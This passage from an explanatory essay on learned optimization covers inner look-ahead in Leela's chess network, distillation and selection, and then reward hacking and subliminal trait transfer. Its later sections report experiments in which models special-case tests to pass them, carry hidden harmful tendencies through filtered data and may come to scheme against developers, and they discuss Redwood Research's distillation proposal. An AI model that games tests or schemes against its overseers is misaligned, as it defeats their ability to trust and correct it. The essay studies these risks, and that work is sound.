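The two kinds of training can conflict when a network trains on many problems, because all the problems share the same weights. Suppose 90 per cent of problems are easy, with half of the samples correct, and the rest are hard, with 1 per cent correct. Now suppose a change to the weights raises success on the hard problems to 2 per cent but lowers it on the easy ones to 40 per cent. Pass@32 rises from 92.8 to 94.8 per cent, while pass@1 falls from 45.1 to 36.2, so the network depends more on the selector than before. Barakat and colleagues call this kind of conflict between problems negative interference, and prove that it can make pass@1 fall while pass@k rises.

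Training a model for best-of-n doesn't always weaken its single samples. In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, to do well when a learned verifier picks the best of 32 solutions. On the MATH problems, its best-of-32 accuracy rose from 26.8 to 30.8 per cent, and its single-sample accuracy rose from 22 to 26 per cent. The training had therefore not simply made the network rely more on the verifier.

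A version trained with the correct answers instead of the learned verifier raised pass@32 from 60 to 67 per cent, while ordinary reinforcement learning slightly lowered it. In programming, the best version raised pass@16 from 61.6 to 67.1 per cent, and ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8. Chow and colleagues think the model learned to mix its best answers with more varied ones, which is useful only if something chooses among them afterwards.

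The models also adapted to the selector they were trained with. When the learned verifier made the final choice, the model trained with that verifier did considerably better than those trained with the correct answers. Chow and colleagues measured only the network's outputs, so none of these results shows whether it gained or lost an inner search.

### Do good candidates require planning?

A selector can only choose from what the network produces, so the network may have to plan to produce anything worth choosing. In the earlier example of a 20-step solution, the network gets each step right one time in ten, and finding a whole solution takes 66 bits of selection. Choosing among 1,000 samples supplies about 10 bits, so the network's own rules of thumb or planning would have to supply the other 56. The network would then have to get each step right about 71 per cent of the time for one sample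 in 1,000 to be correct.

The best reply is that outside search can do the planning if a checker can judge single steps. The search then needs about ten samples per step, and the network doesn't have to improve. Chess engines similarly assemble long plans from moves that the network proposes one at a time. The network has to suggest which moves to consider, but it doesn't have to predict how the game will continue.

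This reply is convincing only for some tasks. Even in chess, a winning sacrifice looks like a blunder to anyone who doesn't see what follows. A network with no look-ahead might give it so little probability that the search never tries it. Outside games, few evaluators can tell whether unfinished work is on the right track. For example, someone who can judge only finished business plans needs a network that already writes coherent ones, so more of the planning has to happen inside the network.

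Language models can also plan in writing. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) trains models for external search, in which a program explores possible moves, and for internal search, which the model does in its own text. Written planning is easier for people to inspect than a calculation within a single pass. But the network still determines which possibilities are considered, so a search in the chain of thought isn't outside the network in the sense the argument requires.

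Hubinger and colleagues expect complex search to be easier for a network that can save and recall intermediate results. A chain of thought gives a language model this ability. The limit on computation in a single pass is therefore weaker evidence against inner search in a model that writes out its reasoning than in a chess network.

### Predicting people who plan

A predictor might learn to plan even if nobody asks it to solve anything. People often search for the best way to get what they want, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting them may require a process similar to human judgment. A network that can reason about how people optimize could perhaps use the same process to do its own optimization. Selection that begins after pretraining comes too late to prevent the network from learning to do this.

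Planning does help to predict people, at least in board games. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, took networks trained to imitate human players and added a tree search of 50 simulations that stayed close to the network's own predictions. They measured how often the most likely move was the one the human had played:

| Human players | Network alone | Network with the best search setting |
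|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% |

In chess, the gain was larger for stronger players, which fits the idea that they plan more deeply. Giving the search too much influence made the predictions worse. At the highest setting, accuracy for the weakest group fell to 47.4 per cent, presumably because the search found better moves than those players did.

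A network that planned a little by itself could therefore lower its prediction loss, so training favors some planning. This effect seems weak, though, because the search improved accuracy by at most about one percentage point. The networks also learned to predict people fairly well without matching their planning. Jacob and colleagues note that the network trained on chess players rated 1900 to 1999 appears to play clearly below their level, except in very fast games, when people have little time to think.

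The search in this experiment was outside the network, so the experiment also shows that a hand-written program can supply some of the planning that prediction requires. That would be difficult to repeat for ordinary text, because there are no exact rules for what a person will do next in a novel or a negotiation, as there are in chess for which moves are possible and who has won. Large language models also have far more capacity than these game networks and predict people in many more situations, so the small gains in chess and Go don't show how strong the push towards planning is in language models.

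### Is an inner search dangerous?

Even if outside search doesn't remove inner search, the inner search may be harmless. Leela's look-ahead concerns chess moves. A language model might run a small search for one step of its work, such as finding a rhyme, without any objective that governs its whole output. Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about optimizers whose objectives and search procedures generalize to the real world.

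An inner search doesn't always determine what the network does, either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes how learned priors, or general preferences for certain kinds of move, can override the look-ahead in Leela's network. Miłosz and colleagues similarly found that in puzzles with a single winning move, the network often computes that move in its middle layers, but the final layer then replaces it with a safer one.

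These examples are only partly reassuring. Leela's look-ahead stays within chess because the network has never learned about anything else. A language model learns from text about the real world, much of it written by people pursuing their own plans, so an inner search could cover far more than the next move in a game. A preference that overrides the search in some chess positions might also fail to override it in situations unlike those in the training data.

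Hubinger and colleagues assume that a network with an inner search will have a coherent objective, but acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. Many inner searches may be harmless if search is not sufficient. If it is not necessary, a network with only rules of thumb could still push consistently towards a harmful result, and moving all of the search outside the network would not prevent that.

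## Does distillation move the search into the network?

A network trained on the results of a search learns to reproduce those results, but not necessarily by searching. It may have learned fast rules of thumb that usually give the same results, or it may have learned to run a search within a single pass through its layers. A network that produces text may also have learned to write out a search in its chain of thought before it answers. One network can combine these methods.

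### Direct and amortized optimization

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, borrows a distinction from statistics. A direct optimizer solves each problem when it comes up, by searching for the highest-scoring option. An amortized optimizer learns from many solved problems to map a new problem directly to a solution.

In chess, let Q(s, a) be the value of move a in position s. A direct optimizer works out

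a*(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a),

the move with the highest value, afresh in every position. An amortized optimizer uses many positions for which someone has already worked out a*(s). Training looks for the weights φ that make a network f agree with these answers as closely as possible:

φ* = argmin_φ Σₛ loss(f_φ(s), a*(s)).

After distillation, the network only has to compute its output for the position on the board. The word "amortized" fits because the computation used for the original searches is spread over all the later uses of the network.

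A direct optimizer can spend more time on a harder problem and handle an unfamiliar one, as long as it can score the options. An amortized optimizer depends on the new problem resembling the ones it was trained on. Suppose two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string, and a program replaces the string with its hash after every turn. The first player wins if the hash begins with a 1 after ten turns. A direct optimizer can try all 1,024 possible games. But hashes look random, so no rule of thumb about the current string will help a network. It would have to memorize the outcomes or calculate the hashes itself.

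AlphaGo Zero uses both methods. Its tree search is a direct optimizer, and training its network on the search results is amortized optimization.

The function a network learns in training may itself include a small search, so calling the network amortized doesn't rule out search inside it. The Conjecture post counts model-free reinforcement learning as amortized. This method trains a network without giving it a planning procedure, yet *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* cites Bush and colleagues (2025), who found planning inside a network trained this way on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

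### How to tell rules of thumb from a search

A good rule of thumb and a search will often pick the same move, so other observations are more informative than correct answers:

| What the network learned | Unfamiliar positions | Writing more text | Contents of a single pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of thumb | Accuracy falls where the learned patterns no longer apply | No benefit | Features of the present position |
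| Search within a pass | Accuracy holds up if the necessary lines of play are short | No benefit | Future moves that affect the choice |
| Search in the chain of thought | Accuracy holds up if the network judges the resulting positions well | Accuracy improves as the search grows | Either of the above at each step |

None of these signs is conclusive. A model can write reasoning that has no effect on its answer, and researchers may be able to read a future move from internal states that the network never uses. The evidence is stronger if researchers change the supposed intermediate result and the answer changes with it.

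A single pass through the network leaves little room for an ordinary tree search. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 27,000 possible sequences for the next three moves. The Leela network that researchers have studied most has 15 layers, and each layer can build only on what earlier layers have computed. A search inside it would have to ignore almost all of these sequences.

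*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a 2022 training program for alignment researchers, predicts that networks will learn a messy mixture of rules of thumb and fragments of search. It compares them to a grandmaster with one second to move, who can't calculate much but relies on intuitions formed by years of careful calculation. The post also predicts that networks trained on chess or mazes will not solve them by repeating one clean procedure.

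### Playing strength without search

AlphaGo Zero was far weaker without its tree search. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) gives the full program an Elo rating of 5,185, whereas the network alone reached 3,055, according to *Clarifying mesa-optimization*. Taken literally, the gap means that the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

The post also makes the doubtful claim that 3,055 is above the best human players. AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol, is rated 3,739 on the same scale. It lost one of their five games, which suggests that Lee's level was well above 3,055.

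Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a chess search a network can learn to reproduce. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had the engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and took about 8,864 days of computing time. They trained transformers, the type of network used in most language models, to predict these estimates. To choose a move, a program uses the network to predict the chance of winning after every legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction.

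Their tournament included networks with and without search:

| Network | Playing its most likely move | Playing the move it rates highest | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Largest transformer | not tested | 2299 | 2711 (Stockfish, which supplied its training data) |

AlphaZero and Leela used 400 simulations per move when they searched. In the middle column, a program still uses the network's estimates to compare the legal moves, so a small part of the optimization remains outside the network. The comparison between networks is rough because they received different inputs and training.

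Search improved both AlphaZero and Leela considerably. The largest transformer remained 412 points weaker than Stockfish and would score about 9 per cent against it. Still, a better network can make up for much of the lost search. Leela's network without a tree search came within 52 points of AlphaZero with one.

The transformer solved 95.4 per cent of the 10,000 test puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with search. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles began from a position in its training data, so it had not simply memorized positions. In fast games on Lichess, it reached a grandmaster's rating of 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people often resign in positions that the network might fail to win. When its top five moves all looked certain to win, the network tended to play aimlessly, so Stockfish chose among them.

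These results show that a network can approximate the outputs of a search, but not how it does so. If a network carried out a search layer by layer, extra layers should let it look further ahead. In a test of smaller networks with the number of weights held constant, those with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5, 81.3 and 79.5 per cent of the puzzles. This is slight evidence against a long inner search, though the deeper networks also had narrower layers, which may have offset a benefit from depth.

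### Look-ahead in Leela's network

Researchers have studied the inside of Leela's network more closely. Like AlphaZero's network, it learns to match the visit counts of a tree search. The version they studied learned from searches guided by an earlier Leela network, so it is a clear example of distillation.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Erik Jenner and colleagues looked for future moves inside a Leela chess network. They used the network without its tree search and selected 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker Leela network didn't. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its internal state for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6.

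They tested this by activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal state with the corresponding part from another run, in this case on a slightly altered board where Leela preferred a different move. In the tenth layer, replacing the state of the square where the player's second move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Replacing the state of the most influential unrelated square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 per cent.

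The researchers then looked at how this information reaches the first move. A transformer passes information between squares through attention heads, which assign a weight to each pair of squares. One head in the twelfth layer often links the square of the player's next move to the square of the present move. The network has about 1.5 million of these weights, and setting this one to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

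Other heads link squares that a particular piece could move between, such as those a knight's move apart. When Jenner and colleagues blocked these heads from passing on the consequences of the player's next move, the log odds of the correct present move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles they tested.

Finally, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the player's move two turns ahead (counting the opponent's reply as a turn) from the network's internal states. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

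The three methods make a strong case for look-ahead in these puzzles. But the puzzles were unusually difficult, sacrifices were overrepresented, and each puzzle had a single best line that the network had already found. The effects were also weaker in puzzles where the opponent didn't capture the piece that had just moved. The results therefore don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play. The researchers also didn't test whether it compares several lines, which they would require before calling it search.

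### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to longer lines of play. The network's internal states contained some information about the seventh move, which is the player's fourth. Probes were less accurate for later moves, and their accuracy for the seventh was low but still higher than for a random network.

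The attention head that carries information back from the third move also does so from the fifth. It responds to certain patterns of captures wherever they occur in the line, so the network seems to have learned a method that works at more than one distance. But this head matters most when the line leads to checkmate, and another head matters more in other positions. In some kinds of puzzle, no single head has a strong effect. This mixture of reuse and specialization resembles the messy process that *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted, although the reuse shows that the network learned more than separate rules for each situation.

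Cruz also selected 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good lines of play, in which the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Changing the network's internal state at the square for the third move in one line often made it more likely to choose the other line's first move, as a player who compares where two lines lead would be. This is the best evidence from these studies that the network compares lines internally, but it covers only two short lines. Cruz acknowledges that the tests can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

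### Solutions that the network finds and discards

Even when the network looks ahead successfully, it may not play the move it found. Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek studied such cases in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They passed each layer's state directly to the part of the network that chooses a move, skipping the later layers, to see how the choice changed from layer to layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer's state produced the correct move but the final output didn't. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles.

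Look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. As in solved puzzles, patching and removing attention weights had an effect, though a smaller one, and a probe could decode the player's next move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. The network had found the right continuation, but later layers favored a safer move. Of 8,648 forgotten puzzles, 87 per cent had solutions that involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the correct move with a quiet one.

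To test whether caution caused the change, the researchers pushed the network's internal state in a direction that made it give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. They chose the strength of the push on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where it raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved. On the separate collection of forgotten puzzles, the same push recovered 71.7 per cent. Pushes in random directions did much worse, so arbitrary disturbance doesn't explain the improvement.

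The tree search used in training would not have taught the network to reject these solutions. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits. They think the network learned to be cautious because caution is sensible in most training positions, and then applied it where it was wrong. Distillation thus taught the network to look ahead and to prefer safe moves, but not when to rely on each. With enough search outside the network, the full engine recovers the solutions the network discarded.

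We can't infer from inner look-ahead that winning is the goal that governs the network's choice of moves. A player with that goal who had found a winning sacrifice would normally play it. Leela's network often doesn't, even though its own estimate of the chance of winning is higher for the position after the correct move in 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. Its move choice evidently doesn't always follow either its look-ahead or that estimate.

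The look-ahead still matters. The network solves most puzzles, and the results on the general set imply that it forgot the solution in only about 450 of the 10,000. The steering experiment also shows that a fairly simple intervention can bring a hidden ability back into use. So a wrong move is poor evidence that the network couldn't find the right one.

### Writing the search out

Developers can teach a model the steps of a search as well as its result. John Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. They first trained a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters on games written as text. It learned to track the board, list legal moves and estimate the chance of winning after each one.

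In external search, a separate program ran a tree search using moves, resulting positions and estimates supplied by the model. In chess, this raised the model's estimated rating from 2923 without search to 2988 with 100 simulations and 3209 with 2,000. These ratings are rough because the researchers compared the model with engines rated in fast games, and the model would have been too slow to play at that pace.

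For internal search, the researchers converted search trees into text and trained the model to write such trees itself. The prompt specified how many moves to consider in each position and how many steps to look ahead. The model then wrote out the lines of play, evaluated the position at the end of each, and worked back from those evaluations to choose a first move. In one example, it initially ranked a move to d6 highest, but exploring its three best candidates one step further showed that a capture on g6 was the only winning move.

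The model followed the requested tree shape 99.6 per cent of the time, and it played better when it wrote larger trees. Some of the improvement may come from the extra computation that a longer text gives a model, but the example shows how the search can correct an initial judgment. The final estimates in each line still come from a single pass, so the model combines amortized judgments with a direct search over them, much as AlphaGo Zero does, except that here the same network does both.

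The method builds on Stream of Search, which trained models on written searches. In both, developers choose the search procedure and show it to the model. Reinforcement learning on verified answers does not specify a procedure. It rewards chains of thought that reach the right answer, so a model may learn to try several approaches and abandon those that fail, or to recognize a good approach immediately.

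### How far the chess findings apply to language models

The evidence that language models plan within a single pass is less complete than the evidence for Leela. Jenner and colleagues describe work by Pal and colleagues (2023), who could partly predict a language model's later tokens from its earlier internal states. But that work didn't focus on whether those states affect the model's current choice. The start of a sentence may make its ending predictable, and then the states could contain information about later words without any planning.

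More recent evidence is mixed. Sandmann and colleagues cite Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb instead of a general method. They also cite evidence that language models can discard correct answers in late layers when the prompt contains false examples (Halawi and colleagues, 2024) or when the model tends to agree with the user (2026 work by another team). These cases resemble the forgotten puzzles, but they aren't evidence of look-ahead, because an answer in a middle layer may come from a remembered fact.

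Chess is also unusually well suited to look-ahead and to detecting it. The rules determine exactly what each move does, and many puzzles have one best line. Leela's network receives the whole board at once and has a separate internal state for every square, so researchers know where to look for a future move. A language model writes from left to right, and nobody knows in advance where it might store a plan for an essay or what the best continuation would be. It can also write its plans down, which reduces the need to fit them into one pass through the network.

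Language models may also look ahead and then override the result, but we can't infer from the chess findings how often they plan or how far ahead. Jenner and colleagues likewise say they can't draw immediate conclusions about large language models from their findings.

### Is look-ahead a learned optimizer?

Looking ahead along one line doesn't meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a learned optimizer, which requires a search guided by an explicit objective. The evidence that Leela's network weighs two lines comes closer, but none of these studies found an internal objective that the network uses to rank them. The network's estimate of the chance of winning is a separate output, and the forgotten puzzles show that its move choice can go against that estimate. Leela's network is better described as a set of rules of thumb that includes some look-ahead.

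*Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that a yes-or-no answer isn't very useful. If the definition is loose enough, even attention counts as search, because it picks a few inputs out of many. According to the post, inner optimization will probably increase gradually as models improve, and the ability to make harmful long-term plans matters more than whether a network meets the definition. Treating optimization as a matter of degree fits what researchers have found in Leela, but it makes the claim that a network contains an optimizer harder to test. Researchers would have to measure how many options the network compares, how far ahead it looks and how much the result affects its output.

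The DeepMind model that writes out search trees fits the definition better than Leela's network. It lists options, estimates the chance of winning for each, and picks the best. But its developers chose both the procedure and the objective, whereas a language model that learned through reinforcement learning to search in its chain of thought could have an objective that nobody chose.

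## What besides skill do selected outputs pass on?

A selector accepts an output because of a few of its properties, such as a correct final answer. Training on the accepted outputs makes everything in them more likely, including the reasoning before the answer and any habits the selector did not check for. A network can therefore learn tendencies that nobody selected for, even if the selector makes no mistakes.

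Suppose a badly worded prompt leads a model to consider cheating in 40 of 100 solutions and to actually cheat in 25 of them. A perfect filter removes those 25, but 15 of the remaining 75, or 20 per cent, still discuss cheating. If the model considers cheating in only 5 per cent of its solutions without that prompt, training on the filtered set will make it consider cheating more often, even though none of the solutions in the set involves actual cheating.

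### Honest solutions from a model told to cheat

Three researchers who post under the names ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout created almost exactly this situation in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025). They gave GPT-4o-mini programming tasks with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by special-casing, which means returning the wrong answer on purpose for that one input. The researchers counted this as a hack and built their training data in three steps:

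1. The model wrote solutions under a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's request. The prompt told it to pass the tests even if this took special-casing, and it hacked 28 per cent of the time.
2. The researchers drew ten solutions per problem and kept one that a language model judged to be honest. They also checked many by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed, which left 146 solutions.
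3. They trained the model on these solutions with the system prompt removed.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than the original. A model trained with the prompt unchanged hacked less than it had before training. Training on honest solutions with the prompt that asked for hacks removed produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone. One commenter considered this comparison misleading because the ordinary training kept that prompt and may have taught the model to hack only when told to.

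Other commenters found the result less surprising once they saw the reasoning in the training data. In one example, the model wrote that an expected output was wrong, discussed adding a condition to work around it, and then wrote the correct program. ariana_azarbal and colleagues replied that most of the reasoning was less suspicious than this, and that seven of ten randomly chosen solutions looked innocuous. They also used a language model to count references to the tests. By its count, half of the solutions mentioned a test case, 32 per cent included a stated intention to pass the tests, and 20 per cent included a statement that a test was wrong.

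Another objection was that the filter might have missed some hacks. But the researchers had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the model reasoned and then picked one of two programs. That version needed no judge, because the researchers knew in advance which program was the hack.

The effect also depended on the model. The same data made GPT-4o hack more but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hack less. But in every model, removing the prompt led to more hacking than ordinary training did. Training on the solutions seems to teach a model both to think about hacking and to decide against it, with the lesson that is newer to the model having the larger effect.

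A text can influence how often a model hacks without demonstrating a hack. Anthropic continued the training of pretrained models on invented documents that described Claude either as a model that often hacks or as one that never does, and this changed how often the models hacked. Changing the prompt between sampling and training can also reduce misbehavior. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, models write outputs under a prompt that discourages misbehavior and then train on them under a more permissive one. This made the models less likely to deceive or to write code merely to pass tests.

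ariana_azarbal and colleagues consider their method almost certainly not the reason why leading models hack today. They also had not trained a model on the programs alone, without the reasoning, though they agreed that this would be very informative. If the effect disappeared, a filter that also read the reasoning could prevent it. If it persisted, the tendency would have to be in the programs themselves, where no reader could find it.

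### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Traits can pass through data that seem unrelated to them. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025 and published their study in *Nature* in April 2026. For example, they prompted a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out anything related to the trait and trained a student model on the rest. According to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, the student named owls as its favorite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before training.

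Another of their experiments is closer to expert iteration. A teacher with harmful tendencies wrote chains of thought for mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions, the same filter that rejection sampling fine-tuning relies on. The Decoder reports that the student still picked up problematic behavior.

The effect appeared when teacher and student shared a starting model, such as GPT-4.1, and a short calculation suggests why. Let both start with the same weights, and let δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any prompt, the teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about Jδ, where the matrix J contains the effect of each weight on each output. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is

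η · JᵀJδ,

where η is the step size. The product of this step with δ is η|Jδ|², which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any prompt, even one about numbers, therefore moves the student in the teacher's direction or leaves it where it was on that line. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so its step may point elsewhere.

The calculation gives only the direction of the student's change, and the trait may stay too weak to notice. It also assumes that the student copies the teacher's full probabilities, whereas a real student usually learns from filtered samples. A shared starting model is not strictly necessary either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

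### How robust is the effect?

Later experiments have reproduced subliminal learning but found it fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied its dependence on LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds a correction,

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA,

where α sets the size of the correction and training adjusts only the narrow matrices A and B. The rank r is the number of independent directions the correction can have.

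They trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves, with the model's standard system prompt in place. Before training, 8.9 per cent of the model's answers to questions about its favorite animal mentioned a wolf. After training, the share depended on the rank and on whether the test used the same system prompt:

| LoRA rank | Tested with the training prompt | Tested without a system prompt |
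|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 10.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. It also depended on details that should not matter. Writing "Claude" instead of "Qwen" in the system prompt raised the highest share from 50.4 to 75.8 per cent. When the prompt named the model, the LoRA correction produced most of the effect at the position of the name, and switching the correction off there nearly eliminated the effect.

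The paper's title overstates its evidence. Nief and colleagues found that more animals transferred than Cloud and colleagues had reported for open models. They also could not examine the strongest original results, which came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, because OpenAI does not disclose how the service trains models. Their results do show that one successful transfer is weak evidence of what will happen with a different prompt or training method.

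*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the teacher's prompt to love cats acts somewhat like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to a model's internal states to change its behavior. On this account, the student learns to apply a similar shift because doing so helps it predict the teacher's numbers.

### Can a selector pass on its own preferences?

In these experiments, the student imitated text written by the teacher, whereas a selector usually only scores what the network itself writes. But *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found that scores alone can pass on a trait.

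Kim and Choi had two small models write lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the same base model, prompted or fine-tuned to prefer one animal. It scored each list by the probability it assigned to the list. The student, the model that wrote the lists, then trained on them by reinforcement learning, comparing eight attempts at each prompt. In a parallel run, the judge preferred another animal, and Kim and Choi measured how far the two students' preferences moved apart.

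They tested 48 combinations of student, judge, kind of list and pair of animals, and excluded two because the lists were unsuitable. They established a transfer in 17 of the remaining 46, always towards the judge's animal. When they removed only the difference between the two judges' scores, the transfer disappeared.

Part of the mechanism was ordinary. Judges of invented words preferred strings that shared letters with their animal's name. Judges of number lists slightly preferred larger or smaller numbers, depending on their animal. By favoring such lists, the judge also changed weights that affect the student's choice of animal.

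The shifts were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by a factor of about 1.07, and in several of the established cases the students' sampled answers hardly changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family, but they report that judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers passed those traits on to the students' answers. Their judges scored text by its probability, and a judge that rates answers against written criteria may pass on less.

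Selection can create a preference even when no teacher or judge has it. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, started with lists of uniformly random numbers. They estimated how training on each number would affect a model's tendency to name a certain animal as its favorite. They then trained a new model with some of the numbers left out of the loss, and this changed the animal it named.

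This preliminary result required a deliberate search for the right numbers, and the best choice varied between models and between training runs. There is no reason to expect an ordinary proof checker to select this way. But the experiment shows that selection alone can bias a set of harmless data, so inspecting each accepted output separately would not reveal the problem.

### Can distillation leave bad tendencies behind?

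Filtering works in some cases. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking, researchers removed every hacking example from the fine-tuning data, then trained the model further by reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the model still learned the real task. Penalizing hacks during reinforcement learning also preserved performance, but it required a way to recognize hacks throughout training.

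The contrast with the perfect-labels experiment is smaller than it looks, because the researchers there asked the model to hack and then hid the request, which is a harsh test of a filter. Together, the two results suggest that removing bad outputs helps most when the procedure that produced the rest wasn't pushing towards bad behavior.

Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* builds a safety proposal on this idea. Suppose reinforcement learning has made a model very capable, but has also reinforced so much reward hacking that the model may now be scheming (secretly working against its developers). The developers could have it produce many examples of good work, filter them, and train a weaker, trusted model on what remains. The weaker model might learn the skills without learning to scheme.

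Distillation lets developers choose the examples after the capable model exists. During the original training, they may need the tasks that teach the most, even if the model can earn reward on them by hacking. A model trained with reinforcement learning also tends to learn to exploit the weaknesses of any filter used in that training, whereas a filter for distillation only has to deal with outputs from a finished model. Distillation also costs much less than the original reinforcement learning, so developers could repeat it with different data.

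The proposal depends on several conditions. The trusted model must really be free of the unwanted tendency, and the examples must contain the needed skills. The tendency must also come from some part of the original training that those skills don't require. Redwood Research lists three ways it could still fail:

- Some bad examples may be too subtle for the filter, especially if a scheming model planted them.
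- Harmless examples may reveal enough about the capable model for training to rebuild a similar network, with the same tendencies.
- Training any sufficiently capable model may tend to produce scheming, whatever the examples contain.

Subliminal learning makes rebuilding a similar network more plausible and exposes a conflict in the proposal. The cheapest option is to distill the skills back into the capable model's original base model, but then teacher and student share the same starting weights, the condition under which hidden traits pass most reliably. Using a different base model would reduce that risk but cost more.

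Existing defences against subliminal learning would help only partly. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), the earlier methods for finding or suppressing a hidden trait require knowing which trait to look for. One of them, consensus decoding, combines several data sets for the same task. It can keep a trait out of a model's behavior if only a minority of the data sets carry it, but it doesn't stop the model from learning the trait from any data set that carries it.

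A student can also copy a teacher's ordinary flaws. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, trained a teacher on the outputs of an oracle model, which defined the right answers. They then trained a student to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Teacher hacking occurs when the student keeps getting closer to the teacher but further from the oracle.

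This happened when the student trained repeatedly on a fixed set of responses, but not when the teacher or student generated new ones during training. Tiapkin and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the data, and found that more varied prompts or a larger fixed set also helped. Expert iteration also reuses each batch, so it may have the same problem, although their experiment included no selector.

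### Could a goal pass through a filter?

A preference for owls is very different from a long-term goal, and some of what passes between models may not be a preference at all. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students trained only on numbers came to represent images as closer to the teacher's favorite animal, color or other trait in 53 of 56 cases. The shift was about as large when the teacher hated the trait as when it loved it. In text, however, the teacher's attitude did matter. Students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favorite color in 65 per cent of answers, compared with 3 per cent for students of a teacher that hated it. The numbers therefore passed on both an association with a subject and the teacher's attitude to it.

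Cloud and colleagues call the traits they tested simple and say that complex ones need more research, according to Nature Asia. The harmful behavior in the mathematics experiment is more worrying than a preference for an animal, but a model can give harmful answers without pursuing a goal. The experiments show that unwanted tendencies can survive a filter for correct or harmless outputs, but they don't show that a student acquired a long-term goal this way.

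The calculation with δ doesn't rule this out, because it applies to any small change in the teacher's weights that affects its outputs, whether it encodes a taste or a goal. To test this directly, researchers would start with a teacher that has a known hidden goal, remove every output in which the teacher acts on it, and train a student on the rest. They would then put the student in situations where pursuing that goal means disobeying instructions or giving up reward, and see whether it still pursues the goal over many steps.

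## Can keeping optimization outside the network serve as a safety strategy?

If selected outputs can carry unwanted tendencies past a filter, developers could choose not to train the network on them. They would keep the network a predictor of human text, put the search in a program or in text that people can read, and limit how strongly it selects.

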